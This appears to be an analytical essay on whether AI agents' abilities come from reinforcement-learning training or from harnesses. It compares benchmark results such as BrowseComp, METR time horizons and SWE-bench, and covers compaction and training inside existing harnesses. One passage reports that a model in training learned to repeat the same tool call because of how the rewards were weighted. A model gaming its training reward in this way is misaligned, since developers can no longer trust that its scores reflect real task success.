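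The harness gain came from fixing a problem with the standard format, in which the models' reasoning got worse after the first turn. They gave up early or repeated themselves. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the models' makers trained them mainly on problems that take one turn, such as mathematics questions. The new harness therefore presents every step as if it were the first, by putting the question and all the search results so far into a single message and removing the model's earlier reasoning. This supports Tobin's diagnosis that models struggle with tasks they weren't trained for, but not the remedy, because a programmer fixed much of the problem without changing any weights.

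Rewarding the outcome did not automatically teach good research either. In an early version of the training, long attempts had too much influence on the updates because they contained more steps. The smaller model learned to repeat the same tool call, and its scores collapsed. Nguyen and colleagues fixed this by dividing each attempt's advantage by its number of steps.

Their best agent started from gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with only 20 billion parameters. It scored 28.7% on the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam, up from 17.3% for the original model and slightly above Deep Research's score at launch. But the gain comes from both the harness and the training, and gpt-oss-20b already used tools far more readily than the Qwen models before Nguyen and colleagues trained it.

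OpenAI's approach also worked for Moonshot AI, which trained Kimi-Researcher end to end in 2025. Nguyen and colleagues list its scores as 26.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, almost the same as Deep Research, and 78.8% on FRAMES. But we can't tell from these scores how much reinforcement learning contributed, because Moonshot also supplied a strong base model.

More recent projects have found similar gains. *SearchArt* (2026), from Huawei Cloud, trained Qwen3.5-27B to imitate recorded searches and then used reinforcement learning. The clearest comparison is on BrowseComp-Plus, where every model answers 830 BrowseComp questions by searching the same fixed collection of about 100,000 documents instead of the live web. The score rose from 58.4% to 63.5%. On DeepResearch Bench, which grades long reports, it rose from 44.7 to 52.6. *DR Tulu 2*, by Chen, Faria and colleagues, trained a four-billion-parameter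 model. Its average accuracy on live web searches rose from 27.5% to 35.4% after practice on the live web, and to 38.2% after practice in a simulated one. The simulation was also about 260 times cheaper.

*SearchArt* also reports some evidence of what the model learned. On BrowseComp, the typical search stayed at 20 turns after training, but the longest tenth of searches ran to about 99 turns or more, up from 81. The trained model was more persistent when a question was hard. A wrapper can supply some of this persistence. Rodionov's script, which reminded an agent of its goal and told it to continue, also raised scores without training.

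In these before-and-after comparisons, the training stage by itself improved scores by about 2 to 11 points, far less than the 50-point gap between GPT-4o with browsing and Deep Research. However, these experiments may understate the effect of agent training, because none of them started from a pure chat model. QwQ-32B had already learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 61% on BrowseComp before Huawei trained it further, which suggests that Alibaba had trained it to search.

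### Wrappers built to copy Deep Research

Developers started building open copies of Deep Research soon after its launch. Most put a harness around an existing model, and the choice of model mattered a lot. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* used a subset of BrowseComp to test copies that ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small chat model. One answered none of the questions, and an improved version answered 10%. The better harness helped, but it did not bring the small model close to Deep Research's performance.

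*BrowseMaster* (2025) did much better with a stronger model. Its harness uses two versions of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. One plans the investigation, and the other searches by writing programs. Together they answered about 30% of a sample of 200 BrowseComp questions, whereas the model alone answers almost none. On the Chinese version of the benchmark, BrowseMaster beat Deep Research by about four points.

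That result is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of Fulford and Tobin's view. DeepSeek had trained R1 to reason but not to browse, and a well-designed harness was enough to make it a competitive research agent on one benchmark. On the English questions it still fell about 20 points short. It may have lacked skills that only training provides, or its base model may have been weaker than o3's, and the scores don't show which.

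The harness still matters after agent training. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026), GLM-5.0, an open-weight model, answered 44.6% of BrowseComp questions in a plain loop and 60.0% in a harness that managed its history better. This 15-point gain is larger than any of the training gains above. Fulford and Tobin were probably right that training works better than a hand-drawn graph for open-ended research. But their comparison of training with "gluing" models together leaves out a third possibility, that a trained model also needs a good harness.

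### Harness work compared with waiting for a better model

A more practical argument for training is that building a harness isn't worth much effort, because the next model will make most of the harness unnecessary. This argument doesn't depend on what wrappers can achieve in principle.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* makes this argument using the example of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. METR worked hard to improve its own harness, which outperformed many commercial ones on METR's tests. But according to the commenter, METR would have gained more by waiting six months for AI companies to improve their post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. The commenter also points out that Claude 4 Opus scored 67% on SWE-bench with only a shell, not far below the 74% given for comparison.

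The post itself argues the opposite. Companies race to build the next model before learning what the current one can do, it says, so every model has an "overhang" of untapped abilities. Users discovered most of GPT-3's known abilities only after its release. Another participant thinks benchmarks like SWE-bench are the wrong place to look for this overhang, because companies have already trained their models heavily on similar tasks. Messier work may have more left to gain. For example, after having a model run a small business, Anthropic concluded that many of the model's mistakes very likely came from a lack of scaffolding, such as careful prompts and easier business tools.

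METR's experience is good evidence about where an outsider should spend time. It is weaker evidence about what harnesses can do, because a small nonprofit team was competing with the post-training budget of a large company. Six months of waiting may also bring a better base model, so reinforcement learning may not account for all of the improvement.

One participant in the thread suggests it would be fairer to ask whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's models if someone drew out everything they could do. BrowseComp scores allow a rough comparison. In August 2025, DeepSeek-R1 scored about 30% with an elaborate harness. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 scored 90.4% while simply keeping its whole history in a context window of a million tokens, and Steel.dev lists a gain of less than one point from compacting that history. OpenRouter, a company that sells access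 to many models, got 89.0% from Claude Opus 5 in August 2026 with an outside search service and a limit of 25 search turns. A better harness would surely raise R1's score today, but it would have to roughly triple the score to match the newer models.

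## The case that training mainly makes agents more reliable

Kimi K3 answers about three times as many BrowseComp questions as DeepSeek-R1 did in an elaborate harness. That gap doesn't show whether the newer model can do things that R1 couldn't, or does the same things with fewer mistakes. Someone can accept all the evidence for agent training and still argue that the training mostly reduces mistakes.

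### Skills the model already has

A language model's pretraining text includes manuals, bug reports, code reviews and forum threads in which people try something, fail and try something else, and the model has probably learned something from them. When Codex added a diagram to a README, its first action was `cat README.md`, a command that appears in many tutorials. On this view, a model has most of the skills an agent needs before it is trained as an agent, but it uses them inconsistently. For example, it reruns the tests after some edits but not others. Training makes it use those skills reliably.

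This account fits how reinforcement learning works, since GRPO can only strengthen behaviour that appears in the model's own attempts. The rewards also carry very little information. Mehta and colleagues' training run used about 13,800 attempts. If each attempt had returned only a pass or a fail, all the rewards together would have held less than two kilobytes. With sixteen possible grades, the total would still have been under seven kilobytes. That could be enough for a model to learn which of its habits work, but it seems far too little for it to learn software engineering from scratch.

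Some evidence supports this view. Nguyen and colleagues raised one model's FRAMES score by 10 points with a new harness and no training, so the model must already have had the ability that the standard format was suppressing. The best-known result of this kind is from Yue and colleagues, who found in 2025 that untrained models catch up with trained ones when both get many attempts.

But a small amount of reward information doesn't rule out new skills in principle. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and the results of its own games, though it needed millions of games. And a model can have every component skill without being able to combine them. Tobin complained that untrained models handled the decisions in a long task badly. Learning to make those decisions could count as a new skill or as better use of old ones, depending partly on how "skill" is defined. The latent-skill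 argument is also stronger for programming, which people document in great detail, than for clicking through websites, which they rarely write about.

### Cheap inference and expensive training

In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that end-to-end optimisation would make at most a marginal difference to how well agents worked. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed and expected a large difference. He also knew of no natural task on which splitting the work among several model calls beat a good prompt, and AutoGPT's record gave little reason to expect that one would be found.

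Another participant in the discussion cited Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. According to the project's page, *Voyager* (2024), the harness queries GPT-4 without changing its weights. The harness sets the agent a series of goals, stores working programs in a library of skills, and returns errors and game feedback to the model so it can correct its code. Removing parts of this harness made the agent perform worse.

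The same participant then argued that training an agent is expensive, while running an existing model a few more times is cheap. For many tasks, someone will therefore build an ugly harness that does the job passably before anyone trains a model to do it well. Habryka accepted the example but suspected that outsiders built harnesses because they couldn't train GPT-4, and that OpenAI, given the same problem, would probably use a lot of reinforcement learning and a much simpler harness.

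The economic argument depends on how often people need the task done. Suppose training costs a million dollars, and a harness reaches the same quality for an extra two dollars per task. Training then pays for itself only after 500,000 tasks. That favours harnesses for rare or new kinds of work, and training for work that millions of people want, such as coding and web research. OpenAI first trained agents for roughly these kinds of work.

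Events since 2023 have given more support to Habryka's view. The leading developers now train their general models as agents, which they would be unlikely to do for a marginal gain. With Deep Research, the trained agent also came first. But a cheap copy followed about two weeks later, when Perplexity, an AI search company, released a rival that scored about 21% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 26.6% for Deep Research. That left Perplexity little time for training. "Passable" seems to describe its result fairly, although Perplexity had the advantage of copying a product that OpenAI had already shown to work.

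### How small errors limit long tasks

A modest improvement in reliability can look like a new kind of autonomy. Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, and any error makes the whole task fail. If the steps are independent, the agent completes the task with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step | Steps at which success falls to 50% | Steps at which success falls to 80% | Chance of completing 500 steps |
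|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 0.7% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 | 8% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 61% |

Halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the length of task the agent can complete at any given success rate. Raising the success rate on each step from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance of completing a 500-step job from under 1% to about 60%. Few people would call the improvement on a single step a new ability, but a user who saw only the finished jobs could easily conclude that the agent had learned to plan.

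### METR's time horizons and the half-life model

METR's measurements offer a way to test this arithmetic. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR hires skilled people to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve of this form:

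S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here S(t) is the agent's predicted success rate on tasks that take people a time t, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which predicted success is 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which it is 80%. Both measure task difficulty in human working time, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

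Horizons have grown quickly. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, it estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. The suite has since become too easy for the best models, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. By November, METR staff were describing the relevant abilities as harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

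In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple explanation for METR's original results: an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. This is the pⁿ formula with human minutes in place of steps. The success rate then falls exponentially with task length, as in radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

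On this model, a steady fall in the error rate is enough to explain the steady growth in horizons, without any new kind of skill. That would be good support for the reliability view. It would be weaker evidence about agent training in particular, because the models METR tested also differ in size, pretraining and much else.

The half-life model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon will be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, times its 50% horizon, whatever its error rate. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise. But nearly all the ratios that miss the predicted 0.322 are below it. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, or ratios of about 0.17 to 0.25. Zhao's *Within-task hazards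 of AI agents* (2026), which analyzed METR's enlarged suite, found ratios of 0.25 or less for nine of the ten frontier models. Claude Opus 4.5 is an extreme case. METR first estimated its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at under half an hour, a ratio of about 0.1.

Errors in the human times probably don't explain the pattern. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But if every task takes people twice as long as METR believes, both horizons double and their ratio stays the same.

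### Why the 80% horizon is so short

The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours on the easy half of the tasks and 20 minutes on the hard half. It fails at a constant rate on each task, but over the whole mixture its 50% horizon is about 55 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 13 minutes, a ratio of 0.24. The hard tasks bring the success rate below 80% early on, and the easy ones then slow its decline.

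Ord anticipated this possibility in a footnote, and METR's repeated runs provide direct evidence for it. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If task length alone determined the chance of success, most tasks in that range would have had mixed results.

The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks barely get harder for AI systems as the time humans need rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon falls inside that range, so a small change in measured success could move it a long way. This may partly explain its strange ratio.

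Recovery from errors is the other common explanation. METR's original paper reports that, in transcripts of failed runs, newer models were much better at adapting after a mistake instead of repeating the action that had failed, so errors are clearly not always fatal. But recovery doesn't automatically lower the ratio. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps and recovers from half of those errors, its fatal error rate is 0.5%, so both horizons double and their ratio stays the same. The ratio falls only if the risk of failure shrinks as the task proceeds, perhaps because an agent that has understood the task and set up its tools is past the riskiest part.

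In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton and came to believe that an agent's risk of failure does decline during a task. Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale and κ determines how the risk changes. The risk is constant when κ is 1 and declines when κ is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every model, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones. Those values imply 80% horizons between 0.15 and 0.28 times the 50% horizon, a range that covers most of the measured ratios.

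People had an even lower κ of 0.37. The original half-life paper had already noted that their success rate fell slowly as tasks got longer. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. Ord put the half-life prediction for 12 hours at 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so it should have been only 0.4%. Either people recover from their mistakes much better than AI agents do, or the human curve mixes strong and weak workers, just as the agents' curves mix easy and hard tasks.

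Zhao shows that the horizon curve alone isn't enough to determine whether risk declines within a task or only varies between tasks. When β is 1 or less, a mixture of tasks with constant risks can reproduce METR's curve exactly, and so can some mixtures in which risk rises during every task. Zhao used repeated runs of the same task to measure how much tasks differ, and found no evidence that risk declines within a task and some evidence that it rises for several frontier models. That conclusion holds only if the opening steps of a long task are as easy as they would be in a short one.

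Zhao tested this condition with chains of simple arithmetic in which every step can be checked. The open model Qwen3-8B got all 24 steps of a task right in 697 of 800 runs, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps were the first half of a 48-step task. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop on longer chains. Most of Qwen's decline came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. These were not agent tasks, but the result is evidence against the pⁿ formula's assumption that p is a fixed property of the model. If longer tasks make each step harder, doubling the length lowers the success rate more than the formula predicts, and halving the error rate on short tasks may not double the length of task an agent can finish.

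### Reliability from retries and checks

If agents mainly need to make fewer errors, a wrapper should be able to provide some of the benefit of training. The simplest method is to run the agent several times. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, and a wrapper with a perfect verifier can keep an attempt that worked. Developers of computer-use agents have used a version of this method, running ten attempts and picking the best.

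Without a verifier, the wrapper has no way to identify a correct attempt, and picking one at random leaves the success rate at 30%. Voting can help when correct attempts give the same answer and wrong ones are scattered. If the wrong attempts also share one answer, a majority vote over five attempts lowers the success rate to 16%.

Most real verifiers are imperfect but useful. Suppose one accepts 90% of good work and 20% of bad work, and the wrapper delivers the first accepted attempt. With up to five attempts, the user receives good work 61% of the time. Unlimited attempts raise this to only 66%, because the verifier sometimes accepts a bad attempt before a good one appears. Beyond a few retries, improving the verifier helps much more than adding attempts.

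The arithmetic also assumes that attempts are independent, and METR's data show that they are far from it. According to Zhao, 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were unanimous, either all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected under independence. For GPT-5 on the two-hour tasks, a success rate of about 50% would suggest that five attempts succeed 97% of the time. But only the third of tasks with mixed results can benefit. If the agent succeeds half the time on those, five attempts raise the overall rate to about 66%. (Some of the tasks that GPT-5 failed six times may still be within reach, since a task with a 10% success rate fails six times in a row slightly more than half the time.)

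Checking during a run can be more efficient than repeating the whole run. In the pⁿ model, suppose an agent gets 99% of its steps right and a checker catches half of the errors in time to retry the step. The task length at which the agent succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to about 137, almost the same as if training had halved the error rate. Voyager does this kind of checking when it runs code, reads the errors and corrects the program. In Zhao's arithmetic task, giving steps 25 to 48 as a new task that started from the correct intermediate value brought the error rate back to that of a short task. A harness could do the same by splitting a long job at points where it can verify the work so far.

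This works well for software, where the harness can run tests after each change. It is much less useful for a market overview, where nobody can be certain that the first half is correct. Changing harnesses without adding a good check may improve results very little. METR, for example, saw no significant gain from replacing its own harness with Claude Code or Codex.

### How long an agent can be left alone

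Reliability is part of autonomy, because how long someone can leave an agent alone depends on how likely it is to go wrong in that time. If training cuts the error rate enough for a user to check the work once a day instead of once an hour, the agent has become more autonomous in practice, even if it hasn't learned any new skills.

Even the formal distinction between reliability and capability depends on whether you measure single steps or whole tasks. Making fewer errors per step is a gain in reliability, but on a long enough task it can turn 64 straight failures into regular success, which is a capability gain by any practical definition.

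A given horizon also allows much less autonomy than the headline figures suggest, because few people would hand over work that fails half the time. On Ord's half-life model, an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours has a 99% horizon of seven minutes. On the Weibull model with κ at 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 25 seconds. Ord regards such figures as deeply uncertain, and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one accurately would require many more tasks, most of them very short. When a user needs 99% reliability, cutting rare errors matters more than adding a new skill.

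The two views still differ on what a wrapper can achieve. If there is a cheap and accurate verifier, retries and checks can provide much of the reliability that training does, though each task costs more. Without such a verifier, or when an action such as a payment allows no second attempt, the model has to get it right the first time. For that kind of work, Fulford and Tobin could be right that no thin wrapper matches a trained agent, even if training only makes the model more reliable at things it could already sometimes do.

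## The case that model and harness are one trained system

A third view is that the model and the harness form one system, because developers now train models inside the harness they will sell them with. Training adapts the weights to that harness's tools and prompts, while engineers adjust the harness to suit the model. On this view, a good result comes from the two together, so it is a mistake to treat them as separate parts and argue about which matters more, as in the first two views.

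A little arithmetic makes this testable. Let S(m, h) be the score of model m in harness h. Take an untrained model m₀ and the same model after training in harness A, called m₁. Then test both in harness A and in some other harness B. The fit between the trained model and harness A is

F = [S(m₁, A) − S(m₀, A)] − [S(m₁, B) − S(m₀, B)]

The first bracket is the gain from training measured in harness A, and the second is the same gain measured in harness B. Suppose training raises the score from 50% to 60% in A and from 50% to 57% in B. F is then 3 points, and the other 7 points remain when the model runs in B. If F were zero, the whole gain would come from the model. If F were 10, the gain would disappear outside A, and the strictest form of the third view would be right.

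### Codex and its models

OpenAI's coding agent Codex is a good example of a model and a harness that developed together. At its launch in May 2025, it ran on codex-1, a version of o3. According to *Introducing Codex* (2025), OpenAI trained codex-1 with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks in various environments. The aim was a model that writes code in the style human reviewers prefer, follows instructions precisely, and reruns tests until they pass. In the product, each task ran in its own isolated cloud container without internet access and typically took 1 to 30 minutes.

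OpenAI also published the standing instructions that codex-1 received in the product. They required the model to wait for every terminal command to finish, save its changes with the version-control program Git, and leave no stray files behind. They also included the sentence "Only committed code will be evaluated." That is odd to tell an agent working for a customer but makes sense in training, where a verifier grades the final state of the project. OpenAI therefore probably used similar instructions in training and in the product.

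The same announcement contains some evidence against a tight fit between model and harness. OpenAI reported that codex-1 did well on its coding tests "even without AGENTS.md files or custom scaffolding". (AGENTS.md files contain users' guidance for agents working on their project.) But the company also released a smaller model, a version of o4-mini designed specifically for Codex CLI.

OpenAI trained later models more specifically for its product. Its *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) announced GPT-5-Codex that September. VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils new model GPT-5-Codex optimized for agentic coding* contrasts the model with the general-purpose GPT-5 and says it was trained on real engineering work, from debugging to large-scale refactoring. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max followed two months later. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) says the model's training included tasks meant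 to make it a better collaborator in Codex CLI. OpenAI recommended its Codex models only for coding in "Codex or Codex-like environments", which comes close to endorsing the third view.

The harness changes with the model, too. Codex CLI contains separate instructions for particular models, as Bolin explains, so a user who switches models may also switch part of the prompt. OpenAI updated the Codex harness when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It reported that the new model and harness together completed web tasks 1.9 times as fast as the existing set-up with GPT-5.6 Sol, but that figure doesn't separate the effect of the new weights from that of the new harness.

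But less than a year after codex-1, OpenAI began merging this work into its general models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, from March 2026, presents GPT-5.4 as the first mainline reasoning model with the coding abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex, and says the name was chosen partly to make it simpler to choose a model in Codex. GPT-5.4 roughly matched GPT-5.3-Codex on two benchmarks. It scored 57.7% against 56.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software problems, and 75.1% against 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work on the command line. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* shows that by November 2026 the same two models served Codex, ChatGPT Work and outside developers.

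If good coding required a model fitted to one harness, the general model should have lost more. But OpenAI presumably kept Codex tasks in the general model's training, so the merger doesn't show that training in the harness was unnecessary. One model may be able to fit several harnesses.

### How compaction moved into training

Harnesses originally handled compaction, but OpenAI now trains models to do it. Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026) explains that without compaction, an agent's requests fail once its history outgrows the context window.

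In an early version of Codex, the user typed `/compact` to replace the conversation history with a summary. The harness sent the model the conversation along with instructions for summarising it. Any competent chat model can write such a summary, but it may leave out something the agent will need later. If the summary omits why a fix failed, for example, the agent may well try the same fix again.

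OpenAI describes GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as its first model "natively trained" to work across several context windows by compaction. It doesn't explain the method in the announcement, but reinforcement learning on whole tasks would be an obvious one. The model writes the compaction summary itself, so the trainer can treat it like any other action. For example, the model might make eight attempts at a job too long for one window. In three of them it records in the summary that a certain test was already failing before the work began, and those attempts succeed. In the other five it leaves this out and spends its remaining time on the wrong problem. The three successful attempts get a positive advantage, so the trainer makes everything the model wrote in them more likely, including the summaries, without anyone having to specify what a good summary contains.

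OpenAI has seen GPT-5.1-Codex-Max work on a task for more than 24 hours. The model scored 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 73.7% for GPT-5.1-Codex, and 58.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 52.8%. But it also ran at a higher reasoning effort setting, which lets a model think for longer. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of new training and more compute, which makes it hard to know how much the trained compaction contributed.

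By January 2026, Codex was using a service on OpenAI's servers for compaction, which shortens the conversation history. The shortened history includes an encrypted item that, in Bolin's words, "preserves the model's latent understanding of the original conversation". Users can't read this item to check whether something is missing, as they could with an ordinary summary. Another company's model presumably can't use it either, which makes it harder to test Codex fairly with a rival model. Developers can use compaction outside Codex, though, and OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6.2* lists it among the core concepts of the company's API.

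With GPT-6 Astra, part of Codex's memory moved back into the harness. OpenAI acknowledged that each compaction can lose details, including why a fix failed, so Astra can keep notes in Codex that carry over between context windows. It can also search earlier windows for a requirement or test result missing from the notes. The harness stores and searches the text, while the model decides what to write down and when to look something up. This division of work between model and harness has changed with almost every version.

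Good compaction doesn't necessarily require training, however. *CliffCompaction* (Dettmers, 2026) describes a method that runs in a proxy between the harness and the model and works with Codex, Claude Code and other harnesses. It shortens or drops parts of the history but never rephrases them. Each pass starts from the original text instead of an earlier compaction, so distortions can't build up. On Terminal-Bench, the method cut costs by up to half with equal or better results. On KernelBench, where agents write faster programs for graphics processors, the speed-up reached 2.23 times after 200 steps and 3.58 times after 400, ahead of agents trained for the purpose. Fixed rules in a wrapper can evidently keep an agent productive through a very long session.

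### Training inside an unmodified harness

A company that owns both the model and the harness can connect them however it likes. Huawei's LEGO-RL can train a model inside a harness that someone else wrote, without changing how the harness works. Du and colleagues used it to train Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model, in the open-source harnesses OpenHands and OpenCode and in Anthropic's commercial Claude Code.

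They treat the harness as part of the environment. At each turn t of the agent loop, the harness H converts the current state sₜ (the conversation and the project's files) into the text the model sees, cₜ = H(sₜ). The model draws its response aₜ from π_θ(· | cₜ), and the harness carries out any tool calls in it, producing the next state sₜ₊₁.

The trainer adjusts only the model's weights, θ. The harness, H, stays fixed, but it supplies the text and executes the actions at every turn, so training maximises success in that particular harness. Because the objective doesn't reward success in any other harness, the model could become fitted to the one it trained in.

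The engineering problem is to record each attempt accurately. Claude Code normally sends its requests to Anthropic, but Du and colleagues point it at a proxy that accepts requests in Anthropic's format and passes them to the Qwen model. To calculate an update, the trainer needs the probability of the exact tokens the model wrote, and it can't reliably recover those tokens from the harness's history. For example, a harness may reformat the arguments of a tool call before including them in the next prompt, which keeps the meaning but can change the tokens.

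The proxy therefore records the tokens and their probabilities as the model produces them. When the next request arrives, the proxy matches earlier tool calls by their identifiers instead of their wording, which resolved 207 of 222 apparent mismatches in Claude Code runs. For each token, it also records which of the model's experts were active, so the trainer can use the same ones. With correct records, the original and recalculated probabilities had a correlation of 0.9993, but this fell to 0.75 when an early version of the software shifted the expert records by one token.

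When a harness compacts the history, Du and colleagues leave the rewritten history out of the training updates. Their method can therefore train a model in a harness that uses compaction, but it doesn't teach the model to compact, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to do so.

They trained a separate copy of the model in each harness on the same 2,699 tasks. These are the results on SWE-bench Verified:

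| Harness | Before training | After training in that harness | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 64.0% | 70.4% | 6.4 |
| Claude Code | 62.4% | 68.2% | 5.8 |
| OpenCode | 57.2% | 66.6% | 9.4 |

The model gained most in OpenCode, where it had started lowest, and the gap between the best and worst harness shrank from 6.8 points to 3.8. This may be because part of the training went into learning how each harness works. The gains are probably slightly overstated, because each score is the highest its run reached during training. The OpenHands run peaked at 70.4% but scored 68.6% at its final check. Du and colleagues also trained only once in each harness, so it is unclear how much the gains would vary from run to run.

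Some of what the model learned should be useful in any harness. In the OpenHands run, it reread a file after editing it in 98.1% of attempts, up from 73.6%. It looked at about seven files before its first edit, up from three or four. In both OpenHands and Claude Code, it ran the tests more often and made fewer malformed tool calls. These habits seem to have improved its consistency more than they widened the range of tasks it could solve. The share of training tasks it solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 83.2% to 87.9%, while the share it solved all eight times rose from 28.3% to 39.4%.

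Other changes depended on the harness. In OpenHands, the model replaced many of its shell commands with the harness's own file viewer, whose share of all tool calls rose from 14.5% to 24.6%. In Claude Code, the share of calls to the special file tools fell from 37.8% to 32.0%. The average response more than doubled in OpenHands, from 43,500 tokens to 90,900, but grew only from about 41,000 to 51,000 in Claude Code. The starting model and the tasks were the same, so the harness influenced what the model learned.

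### Moving a trained model to another harness

If training fits a model tightly to its harness, the gains should disappear when the model moves to another harness. Du and colleagues ran KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev and the model it was trained from, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in all three harnesses. The KwaiKAT team had trained KAT-Coder with imitation and reinforcement learning and reported its results in Claude Code. Du and colleagues didn't run their own trained models in a second harness.

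In Claude Code, KAT-Coder beat the original model by 3.4 points, 66.8% to 63.4%. It beat the original by 4.2 points in OpenCode but scored 0.4 points below it in OpenHands. With Claude Code as harness A, F (the gain in A minus the gain in B) is 3.8 points when B is OpenHands and −0.8 when B is OpenCode. The comparison with OpenHands suggests that the whole gain depended on the harness, but the comparison with OpenCode suggests that none of it did.

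Du and colleagues take the OpenHands result as a sign that a gain in one harness "need not survive another". The warning is reasonable, but it leaves out the OpenCode result. The differences are also small. On 500 tasks, each score has a standard error of about two points, and F combines four scores, so a value of 3.8 could easily be due to chance. The use of Claude Code to report results also doesn't prove that KAT-Coder was trained only in that harness.

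METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did better in METR's own harness than in a preliminary test in the Codex harness, although OpenAI recommended the model only for environments like Codex. Its 50% time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's harness and below one hour in Codex. A tight fit between model and harness would suggest that the model works best in Codex. A simple harness with automatic compaction also seemed to do worse than METR's own, though METR had spent much less time refining the simple harness.

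METR couldn't run exactly the same tasks in each harness, and it suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for somewhat different workflows from those METR's tasks require. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but this finding is unfavorable to OpenAI's harness. The test doesn't give a value for F, which also depends on how the model performed in each harness before its Codex training. That training might have improved performance more in Codex than elsewhere and still left Codex behind. The test does suggest that a model's own harness can be a poor choice for work that the harness wasn't built for.

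Models do seem to move between companies' products without much trouble. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, put GPT-6 Astra into Devin's harness on release day and reported its best results yet on an internal benchmark. This is a customer's endorsement on OpenAI's product page, so it deserves limited weight. Better evidence comes from Mehta and colleagues, who also found that training improved results in harnesses they hadn't used during training.

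When a gain does disappear, the model may have kept the skill and lost only the means of using it. In one failed LEGO-RL run, a smaller Qwen model stopped making proper tool calls and wrote its shell commands as ordinary text, which the harness did not execute. The average attempt shrank from 19 turns to one. Moving a model to a harness with an unfamiliar tool format could cause a milder version of this problem. An engineer could probably fix that with an adapter or a little extra training, whereas a model that had never learned to debug would need much more.

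On this evidence, the third view is right about how developers now build agents but overstates how much training ties a model to its harness. Companies that sell their models to outside developers have a good reason to avoid tying a model to one harness, because their customers use many. Du and colleagues plan to train a single model in several harnesses at once, which would reward it for skills that work in all of them.

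## Computer use: trained models and wrapped models on the same tasks

Computer use means operating software as a person does, by looking at the screen and using a mouse and keyboard. Chat models, reasoning models, specially trained models and elaborate harnesses have all been tested on the same desktop tasks, so their results are easier to compare than those of research or coding agents. Developers also have less room to tailor a model and its harness to each other than OpenAI had with Codex, whose tools it designed, because every agent that opens a spreadsheet has to use the same menus.

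### Teaching Claude to aim a cursor

Until 2024, developers mostly built special tools to suit their models. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it had trained to use software made for people. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* explains that Claude looks at a screenshot and counts how many pixels across or down it has to move the cursor to reach the right place. Anthropic found this skill critical because a model that can't count pixels accurately struggles to give mouse commands.

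Anthropic trained Claude on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and for safety reasons gave it no internet access during training. The skill carried over to other software faster than Anthropic's researchers had expected. Claude would correct itself and try again when it met an obstacle.

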